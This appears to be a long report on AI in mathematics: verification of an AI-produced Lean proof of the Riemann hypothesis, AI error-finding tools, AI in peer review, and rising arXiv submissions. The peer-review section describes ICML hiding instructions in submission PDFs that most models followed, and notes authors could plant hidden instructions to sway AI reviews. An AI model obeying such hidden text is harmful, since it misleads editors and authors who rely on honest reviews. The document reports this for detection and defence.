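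People who could not read the papers could still check the code. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in the release and checking that they were internally consistent without understanding any of them, whereas a referee has to understand a proof to check it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and these points are called the trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected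 value.

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the Lean code fills 175,187 files and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments.

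Alpöge did not publish a written proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the proof's length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was over 250,000 pages, which many reports repeated, but three days later he called that figure a joke. Even at ten pages an hour, which is far too fast for a difficult proof, one person would need about three years of working days to read 60,000 pages. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

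#### A statement from before the proof

That left only the formal statement for people to read, and experts had prepared it years earlier. In March 2023, in the Lean forum thread *Riemann zeta*, Loeffler (2023) announced about 800 lines of Lean that extend the zeta function beyond the region where its infinite sum has a value. The Riemann hypothesis concerns points outside that region, so this extension was essential. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) then described a larger project in Mathlib that included a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement is only two lines long. It says that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function becomes infinite at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one there. Excluding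 s = 1 prevents this artificial value from affecting the statement.

This statement predates Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adapted it to fit. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the theory to prove a known result, Dirichlet's theorem on primes in evenly spaced sequences. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof.

#### The checks

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code on the day of the release and published his results as they came in. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the position at 22:05 UTC that evening:

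| Check | Result at 22:05 UTC, 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Finished at 16:43 with no errors |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical, byte for byte |
| Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted in under 28 minutes |
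| Check the exported proof with the latest con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Compare the theorems with the reference statements, using con-leche | All five match |
| Recheck every file with lean4lean | All accepted, five only after a limit on computing steps was raised |
| Use the older con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean | Declined, because they do not support one definition in the proof |
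| Check the exported proof with Lean's own kernel | Still running |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | Still running |

The comparison of Mathlib files matters more than it may seem to, because it rules out a secretly altered definition of the zeta function.

The independent kernels also mattered because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had bypassed those checks in a similar way in July. The same trick should not get past con-leche, the kernel that Breitner had proven consistent.

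#### Certification the next day

The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's computer finished compiling the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and answers Buzzard's four questions. The proof used Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matched Mathlib's. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

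The certification lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that this kernel was still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November. The announcement therefore seems to have come slightly before the last check on the list was finished. There was little room for doubt, because Lean's kernel had by then accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the export. A much shorter version of the proof has since passed the official kernel's check.

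#### Where expertise came in

The check relied mostly on expert work done before the proof appeared. Loeffler, Stoll and Mathlib's reviewers had to know both number theory and Lean to get the definitions right. The kernels' developers had to understand Lean's logic in detail, and some had worked on this for years. On the day the proof appeared, volunteers reread the definitions and someone had to recognise that "declined" meant that a program was outdated, not that the proof was faulty, but nobody needed to follow the proof's argument for the Riemann hypothesis.

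Claude Code is an Anthropic product, and it was helping to check a proof that Anthropic's own model had largely produced. This is less worrying than it sounds, because Claude Code only started programs and collected their output, and a kernel gives the same result whoever runs it. The worst Claude Code could easily do is misreport that result, for example by running a kernel on the wrong file.

Other people can discover a false report by repeating the check. Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and a digital fingerprint of each file, which shows whether two people have the same file. A sceptic with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can use con-leche to compare and check everything in under four minutes, without compiling anything. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a second full check at the University of Waterloo,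 which started from Alpöge's original files and finished on 21 November with no errors. Rubinstein also used Claude Code, so the two checks are not completely independent, but many others had compiled the code by then.

### Alessandro Masullo's draft

On the same day as Alpöge's release, mathematicians got a second proposed proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, this one written entirely by a person. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, beginning as a graduate student at Stanford, and the draft was 940 pages. His adviser, the number theorist Brian Conrad, had been reading it closely for months. Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft in *Hurried Announcement* between meetings of the society. He wrote that it was "so far looking good" and asked people to check it quickly. The original plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford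 for a year to polish the text before announcing anything.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (quoted in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The Chinese news agency 财联社 gives more detail in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), based on a summary by the mathematician John Baez. Readers thought that one key calculation might be wrong and that another step did not follow. The part that should have reached the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, and the central theorem had neither a statement nor a proof.

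Conrad may well have already known about some of the problems the AI models found, since he had given extensive feedback that Masullo was still working into the text. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the models found in eight hours what an expert had missed in months. Masullo said that the draft was in no condition to circulate and that he knew it had many errors. He also said that the mathematics was complete and only the writing remained. That is hard to judge because the draft is missing its central theorem. Conrad told reporters that a major revision was under way.

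A readable proof is usually easier to check than an unreadable one, but the two releases reversed this. The correctness of Masullo's readable draft is still open, though a well-known expert had spent months on it. Mathematicians had settled the correctness of Alpöge's proof by the following afternoon, even though it was practically unreadable.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians use the word digestion for the work of turning a correct proof into an explanation that others can follow and use. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results from 20 November in order of how far this work had got:

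1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Their proof is written for people to read, and it also has a Lean version.
2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. People can "technically" read this proof and can see its general strategy, which is to build an approximate solution on a computer and then show that an exact one lies nearby. Somebody still has to write it up properly.
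3. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean.

The three results are ordered by how much a mathematician could learn by reading them, not by how certain they are, since all three come with formal proofs.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede wrote about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September, in *After Math* (2026). They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. They think this difference decides whether a problem has really been solved. The two kinds of proof used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. With AI, a proof can be logically correct without being intelligible.

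De Toffoli and Duede want both insight and complete proofs. The geometer William Thurston announced a theorem with a major insight but incomplete proofs, and critics later complained that this had blocked the field instead of inspiring it. De Toffoli and Duede grant that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result "secures certainty". Their later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, adds that proofs are special because you can in principle check one yourself, without taking anyone's word for it.

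Friedman believes theorems that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and would not say that he knows them. He gives the example that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. If you try to picture a line that crosses it three times, you fail, and the failure convinces you. Mathematicians develop intuition by testing claims in this way, and having a kernel check a proof doesn't give them that experience.

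Friedman is partly right about authority. Someone who reads the certification and believes it is trusting Sutherland, the people who wrote the kernels, and Mathlib's reviewers. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, whereas an ordinary authority usually can't offer a way to repeat the work. The check also doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, and reputations have misled mathematicians before.

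The usual reply to all three is that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not checked. De Toffoli and Duede concede that researchers must trust each other when they use tools from outside their area. Even referees sometimes take half a paper on trust. The evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true is far stronger than the evidence for a typical published theorem, which one referee has read in part. It would be strange to accept the typical theorem and reject this one.

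The reply is weaker as a defence of doing without understanding. A mathematician who uses Fermat's Last Theorem without having read the proof can ask someone who has. On 20 November, nobody could answer such questions about the whole Riemann proof. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the theorem, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to adapt the proof's method.

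How much is lost therefore depends on the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved became unconditional at once. Others assume the hypothesis for broader families of functions, which his proof does not cover. Volunteers did not need to know how Alpöge's argument worked to build on it. Within two days, they combined his proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, and the combined proof passed Comparator.

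De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is much stronger for the Navier–Stokes problem. A few days before OpenAI announced its solution, Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that an answer would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because engineers and scientists already know well what their simulations can do. Mathematicians hoped to gain new ideas from working on the problem, so an answer without an explanation leaves out most of what people wanted. Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances.

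Both theorems are still proved. De Toffoli and Duede would reserve the word "solution" for a proof that people understand. That reasonably describes what mathematicians want, but it is a poor test of correctness, because an argument can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

### Digesting the Riemann proof

Mathematicians began working on an explanation almost immediately. Alpöge's note describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that are zero multiple times at the same point, as (x − 1)³ is at x = 1. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Maier explains that Claude's decisive idea was to imitate them with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry information from one family of symmetric functions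 to another. For a sum over the primes of length X, the chain has about √X links.

Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with three AI tools, Claude, Codex and Gemini. A 164-page version was online by 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide concentrates on the original hypothesis and uses the style of classical number theory. It shows that the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two more familiar estimates. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright, and identifies which parts it takes from the Lean code. A reader can therefore see the outline of the argument but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

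Alpöge had predicted that someone would massively simplify the proof, and this took five days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a Lean version of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels, including Lean's own, accepted it the next day in a five-hour Comparator run.

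At 76,000 lines, the new version is shorter than the code from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which a team of people wrote and understood at least in part. But shorter code can be harder to follow, and Sernau's group also published a "readable" edition about four times as long. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but points out that they can at least ask a human author questions.

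## Can AI reviewers find the errors that referees miss?

Most new papers in mathematics have no Lean code, so an AI review is the only computer check they are likely to get. Language models find errors that referees missed, but it is much less clear how many errors they overlook or how much time people lose to their false alarms.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a small trial in which an AI checked a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez, a professor at the Universidad de Guadalajara, confirmed all five by hand. One was in his own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem described certain maps wrongly, though the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had spotted the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other mistakes were worse, because the AI found counterexamples to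 published theorems.

Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but a tool whose flags are right only 80% of the time would also get five out of five about one time in three. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. His main argument is that confirming a reported error takes much less effort than checking a whole paper. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks.

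A larger case involves FrontierMath, a set of 350 mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains for testing AI. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch revised 135 of the problems and removed another 12 after an AI-assisted review, so 42% had contained errors. While the Leipzig project was testing models on its own problems, the problem authors also corrected four of their answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and in the fourth case the author and the model had apparently both been wrong.

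### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool works

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) is an attempt to search papers for mistakes more thoroughly than by simply asking a chatbot to find them. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain why they didn't use a simpler method. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, including its own reasoning, and a few difficult proofs can use all of it up. Running the model many times finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. In their example, each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to check about a hundred issues to find one that matters.

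PAT instead divides the work:

1. One AI agent splits the paper into segments, such as theory and experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
2. The same agent gives more computing time to the segments that look hardest.
3. Review agents each concentrate on one segment, with the rest of the paper available for reference. They follow many lines of reasoning in parallel and combine what they find.
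4. A final agent merges the findings, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems.

The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) version for theoretical papers gave the author a summary of the paper's contributions, a list of possible mistakes and a list of typos (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). PAT doesn't rate papers or recommend whether to publish them.

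### The SPOT benchmark

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged, and used it to test AI models. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of its objections matched a known error (its precision).

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). They call this a 34% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points; PAT found over 60% more errors than the single call. In one paper on Banach spaces, a kind of space used in analysis, the single call accepted a false claim. PAT constructed a counterexample to the claim, which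 invalidated the paper's main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside the 21.1% from 2025, which makes progress look faster than it was. The older figure covers all of SPOT, including 27 cases of duplicated images, none of which o3 caught. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% of the errors when it had four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. They acknowledge that the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

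Even 89.7% is probably too high an estimate for errors in general. SPOT contains only errors that somebody has found and an author has admitted, and errors that nobody has noticed may be harder for AI to find too. Son and colleagues chose recent papers so that models would not have been trained on them, but a newer model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been trained on the retraction notices.

Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms PAT raised on these papers. This is a serious omission, since they argue against simply running a model many times because it raises too many false alarms. False alarms are hard to count, though. SPOT treats every objection that doesn't match a known error as false, but some may be real errors that nobody has recorded. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar collection of mathematics papers and treats its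 false-alarm counts as upper limits for that reason.

### The trials at STOC and ICML

Google offered PAT to authors at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, in November 2025, and at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in January 2026. PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions, about 4,500 of them for ICML. Authors chose whether to take part, and referees never saw the reports. STOC's *Experimental Program* warned authors that the model did not know standard or "folklore" results in their area, so it might wrongly object to steps that relied on them.

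Some authors were clearly glad they took part. Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, said PAT had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm, in time to fix it. Another author reported "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and had to change and add seven or eight pages to fix it. These reports are good evidence that PAT can find serious errors, because the authors knew the work and had good reason to want the objections to be wrong.

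Jayaram and colleagues give these survey results:

| Authors who said that | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| they would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| the feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| the feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found substantive gaps in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Other publications give different figures for how many STOC authors found PAT helpful. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report 97%, but they counted only people who agreed to have their feedback published. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, reports 94% of participants, probably based on the full set of responses. None of the publications explains the difference. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff also report that 81% said PAT made papers clearer, while the other two both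 report about 85%, which suggests those two used the same data. The 92.7% in the table may be slightly lower because it leaves out people who found the tool only somewhat helpful.

The ICML figures are harder to reconcile. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3% of 869 respondents, or about 637 people, rated the feedback very or mostly helpful. But 90.7% of 733 is about 665 people, which is more than 637, so the higher percentage can't come from dropping some of the 869 responses. Somebody must have counted the answers differently, and until Google explains how, the lower figure is safer to quote.

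In the ICML retrospective, 35.4% of survey respondents whose papers contained theory reported that PAT "identified significant theory gaps that took more than an hour to fix". The most widely repeated result, that PAT found gaps in over a third of papers, is broader than the survey supports, because the figure excludes papers without theory and authors who did not respond. Such a gap also does not necessarily make a theorem false. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower at STOC, at 11.6%, because authors there write more rigorous proofs. They still consider that rate high because STOC referees rarely check proofs in full and would probably have missed these errors.

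The trials can't show whether they are right about that. PAT's reports arrived before any referee had read the papers, so the errors it found were ones the authors had missed. There was also no control group, and some authors would have found the same gaps when they reread their work before the deadline. Google could have tested this by giving PAT to a random half of the volunteers and asking experts to look for errors in both groups' papers.

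Survey respondents had also volunteered twice, first to use the tool and then to answer the survey. At ICML, PAT reviewed around 4,500 papers, and 869 people then responded to the survey. Those with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond.

Nobody measured how much time the false alarms took up. The closest figure is the share of authors who considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues regard this share, which was over half, as a strong result, but 44% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents did not rate the feedback that way. An expert author may be able to dismiss a bad objection quickly, but a referee who didn't write the paper would usually need longer.

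### Searching papers for counterexamples

An October 2026 study avoids much of this problem by asking AI for objections that are easy to check. Jasper Dekoninck, Tim Gehrunger and three colleagues ran it for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, and Gehrunger summarises it in Proofs and Prompts. The team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post their work before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples to them.

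After verifying the counterexamples, the team sorted them by severity. An "edge" case contradicts the literal statement, but the author's intention is clear. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which did not exclude 0, would be an example. A "minor" error is easy to fix, and a "major" error requires the author to rework a central claim. The numbers of papers below are calculated from the published percentages.

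| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% (234) | 60.58% (83) |
| Edge | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| Minor | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |

The main result is a fall in major errors from about 6% of the earlier papers to 1.5% of the later ones, but the second figure represents only two of 137 papers. Its 95% confidence interval, about 0.2% to 5.2%, overlaps with the earlier papers' interval of roughly 4% to 8%. If the rate had stayed at 5.95%, you would expect about eight of the 137 papers to have major errors, and the chance of two or fewer would be around 1%. So the rate probably did fall, though perhaps by much less than 4.5 percentage points.

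The evidence for a fall in errors of all kinds is much stronger. GPT-6.1 Sol found at least one counterexample in 64% of the earlier papers and 39% of the later ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

These rates leave out faulty proofs of true theorems. A true theorem has no counterexample, so this search can't detect errors in its proof. Castillo-Ramirez's own faulty proof may be an example, since the theorem still appears to be true.

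Gehrunger thinks the fall most likely happened because authors had started to run their own AI checks and fix what they found, as many of his colleagues say they do. He adds that AI had written part of the recent work, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-written argument. Other possible causes are that the later papers come from a different mix of fields, or that GPT-6.1 Sol learned during training about corrections to some of the older ones.

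The numbers help somewhat in choosing between Gehrunger's two explanations. He reports that over a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use in August and September. If GPT-6.1 Sol had missed every error in a quarter of the papers and nothing else had changed, the share of papers with a counterexample would have dropped from 64% to 48%, but it dropped to 39%. Missed AI-written errors therefore can't explain the whole drop unless many more authors used AI than said so. That is quite possible, but the model is unlikely to miss every AI-written error, so authors' own checks probably account for a good part of the improvement.

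### Blind spots that authors and reviewers share

Even if authors' checks explain most of the fall, the remaining errors are a problem. An author who checks a draft with AI removes the errors that AI can find. If a journal then runs the same model on the paper, the model will find very little, whether or not other errors remain, so a clean report would be weak evidence that the paper is correct.

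The same thing happens when AI writes the paper and revises it until its own review finds nothing wrong. Michael Rozynski, commenting on Castillo-Ramirez's post, pointed out that models also train on published mathematics that contains errors, and expected them to miss more mistakes as a result. If a model has learned a false lemma, it might use it in a proof and then accept it when reviewing that proof. Another commenter, Daniel Tan, replied that developers correct many such errors later in training, with help from automated checkers and human experts.

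Using several different models, as readers of Alessandro Masullo's draft did, should help. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, so the others caught 22 errors that the best one missed.

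All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The same weakness would be worrying in mathematics, where referees look for missing steps. Gaps in proofs may be easier to detect, though, because they often become obvious when a reader tries to get from one line to the next, whereas a detail missing from a psychology paper may be unknowable. A similar experiment with deleted proof steps would test this. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, which presumably accumulate when the results of several systems are pooled.

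A second AI check can also catch errors in the first one. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check proofs in statistics papers with help from Lean. In every run, the draft report contained errors, such as a suggested correction that none of the reviewing agents had proposed. A separate agent compared the drafts with the records of the review and caught these errors before delivery. It had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because it could look up what the other agents had written.

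Shared blind spots could also affect Palomar's AI comparisons of Lean statements with their descriptions, if AI wrote both.

### AI inside formal peer review

Journals and conferences have to decide whether to give AI a place in reviewing itself. Jayaram and colleagues distinguish four roles it could have:

| Role | What the AI does | A risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool for authors | Helps authors find errors before they submit | Weak papers look stronger because their obvious faults are gone |
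| 2. Tool for reviewers | Helps a human reviewer understand the paper and draft a report | Reviewers spend their time checking the AI's claims, or defend wrong ones |
| 3. Supporting reviewer | Writes its own report for a human who makes the decision | False objections affect which papers get in |
| 4. Full automation | Reviews papers and decides which to accept | All papers face the same narrow range of opinions |

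PAT's trials fit the first role. The researchers who devised the scheme expect AI to move gradually towards the third and think the fourth is plausible. They point out that human decisions are also unreliable. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If the committees had decided at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

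AAAI, another large AI conference, has already tried the third role. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores, and AAAI kept all its human reviewers.

In a survey afterwards, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were slightly more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

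These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers find different errors, which is an argument for using both. But only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper. Perhaps they had good reasons to discount it, or perhaps the errors it found were real but not serious enough to affect the decision. Like Google's surveys, this one relied on volunteers, and it measured opinions about the reviews without establishing which objections were correct.

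Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science paid human experts for reviews and compared them with AI reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), they report that the AI reviews were better "by every measure we could construct". They also mention two earlier comparisons from medicine with opposite results. None of this shows how AI would compare with a specialist checking a hundred-page proof, since reviewers in most other fields have no proofs to check.

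#### Rules for reviewers

Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI. ICLR allows reviewers to use language models but requires them to disclose that use and holds them responsible for their reviews. In astronomy, AAS's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* forbid referees to use any model that might train on the papers they upload, because submissions are confidential.

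ICML offered its reviewers two sets of rules for 2026. Policy A banned them from using language models. Policy B let them use one to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to ask for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, which a language model would read but a person would not see. It told the model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The conference found signs of AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A, and a person inspected each case. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers. ICML rejected all 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

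ICML rejected the papers because reviewers had broken an agreement. It didn't judge the quality of the AI-assisted reviews, so the episode isn't evidence that they were bad. The count of 795 reviews is a minimum, because the method mainly catches people who paste a whole paper into a chatbot and copy out the answer, and anyone who knew about the hidden instruction could easily avoid being caught.

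The method also exposed a weakness in AI reviewing. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. An author could use the same method to hide other instructions, such as to praise the paper or ignore section 4. Journals that use AI reviewers therefore need to check papers for hidden text first. Formal checking doesn't have this problem, because a kernel doesn't follow instructions hidden in a paper.

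#### What remains untested

NeurIPS has designed a better experiment than the earlier pilots. It planned to assign volunteer reviewers at random, paper by paper, to work without AI, with an AI they could use as they liked, or with an AI and structured guidance. Senior committee members would then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they were reading. The experiment should show whether AI help leads to reviews that these members prefer. It would not directly show whether reviewers catch more errors, because the assessors may miss the same ones. No results appear to be public yet.

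No mathematics journal appears to have published results from a trial of AI-assisted refereeing. The nearest evidence comes from computer science conferences, where deadlines are short and many papers report experiments. A mathematics journal referee may have months to review a paper and is often the only person who checks its proofs.

Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check when a paper is submitted, and that referees examine any concrete objections it raises. Focusing on concrete objections is sensible, since a referee can test a counterexample quickly but may spend a day on a vague complaint that a step is unclear. A journal could try this on papers it has already refereed. It would need to record how many objections were right and how long the referees took to check them. It would also need experts to read some of the papers in which neither the referees nor the AI had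 found anything, to estimate what both had missed.

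## Is expert checking time keeping pace with new papers?

Mathematicians posted about a third more papers in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Nobody has counted the hours experts spend refereeing, but the supply of referees has almost certainly grown more slowly. Unless AI takes over much of the work, each paper will get less attention or wait longer for it.

### The growth in submissions

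Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, counted 4,040 new mathematics papers on arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56% in seven months. Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, thinks the journal system can't absorb even a 50% increase. He also thinks January 2027 could easily bring more than twice as many papers as January 2026.

Craven's starting month, January 2026, was a quiet one. arXiv's *Authors and titles for January 2025* (2025) has 4,346 entries, and its *Authors and titles for August 2025* (2025) has 4,193. If Craven counted the same way, the January 2026 total was 7% lower than a year earlier, and the August 2026 total was 50% higher.

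Longer periods are safer to compare. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found 47,127 entries in the mathematics lists from January to August 2026, up 33.5% from 35,307 in the same months of 2025. These lists include papers from neighbouring fields that also appear under mathematics, but the rise is almost the same (33.3%) among papers whose main category is mathematics.

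Much of this growth is common to other sciences. Nee and colleagues predicted the number of mathematics entries in 2026 from a weighted average of other arXiv subjects that had closely tracked mathematics from 2018 to 2025. They predicted 42,113 entries, 19% more than in 2025. The actual number was 11.9% above the prediction. The gap doesn't measure how much of the rise AI caused, because researchers in the other subjects use AI too.

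*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv in all fields nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Data & Society published a graph showing that arXiv's rejection rate rose after 2023.

On 1 October, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit on submissions, which Cutts (2026) gives as two a month in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Judging by the mathematics figures, the limit may have had so little effect on the total because few people were submitting enough papers to exceed it. Of almost 59,000 author names on mathematics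 papers from January to August, only 289 appeared on ten or more, and one person could have submitted 16 in that time under the new limit.

### How many of the papers used AI?

The largest study of AI use in mathematics papers is *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026). It covers all 32,944 arXiv submissions between 1 March and 20 August 2026 that listed mathematics as a category. A language model searched each paper for statements disclosing AI use and had to support every answer with a quotation. Volunteers were still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand when the study came out.

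| | March 2026 | 1–20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that disclose any AI use | 4.75% | 24.14% |
| Papers that disclose a substantive use, such as help with a proof | 1.39% | 14.09% |

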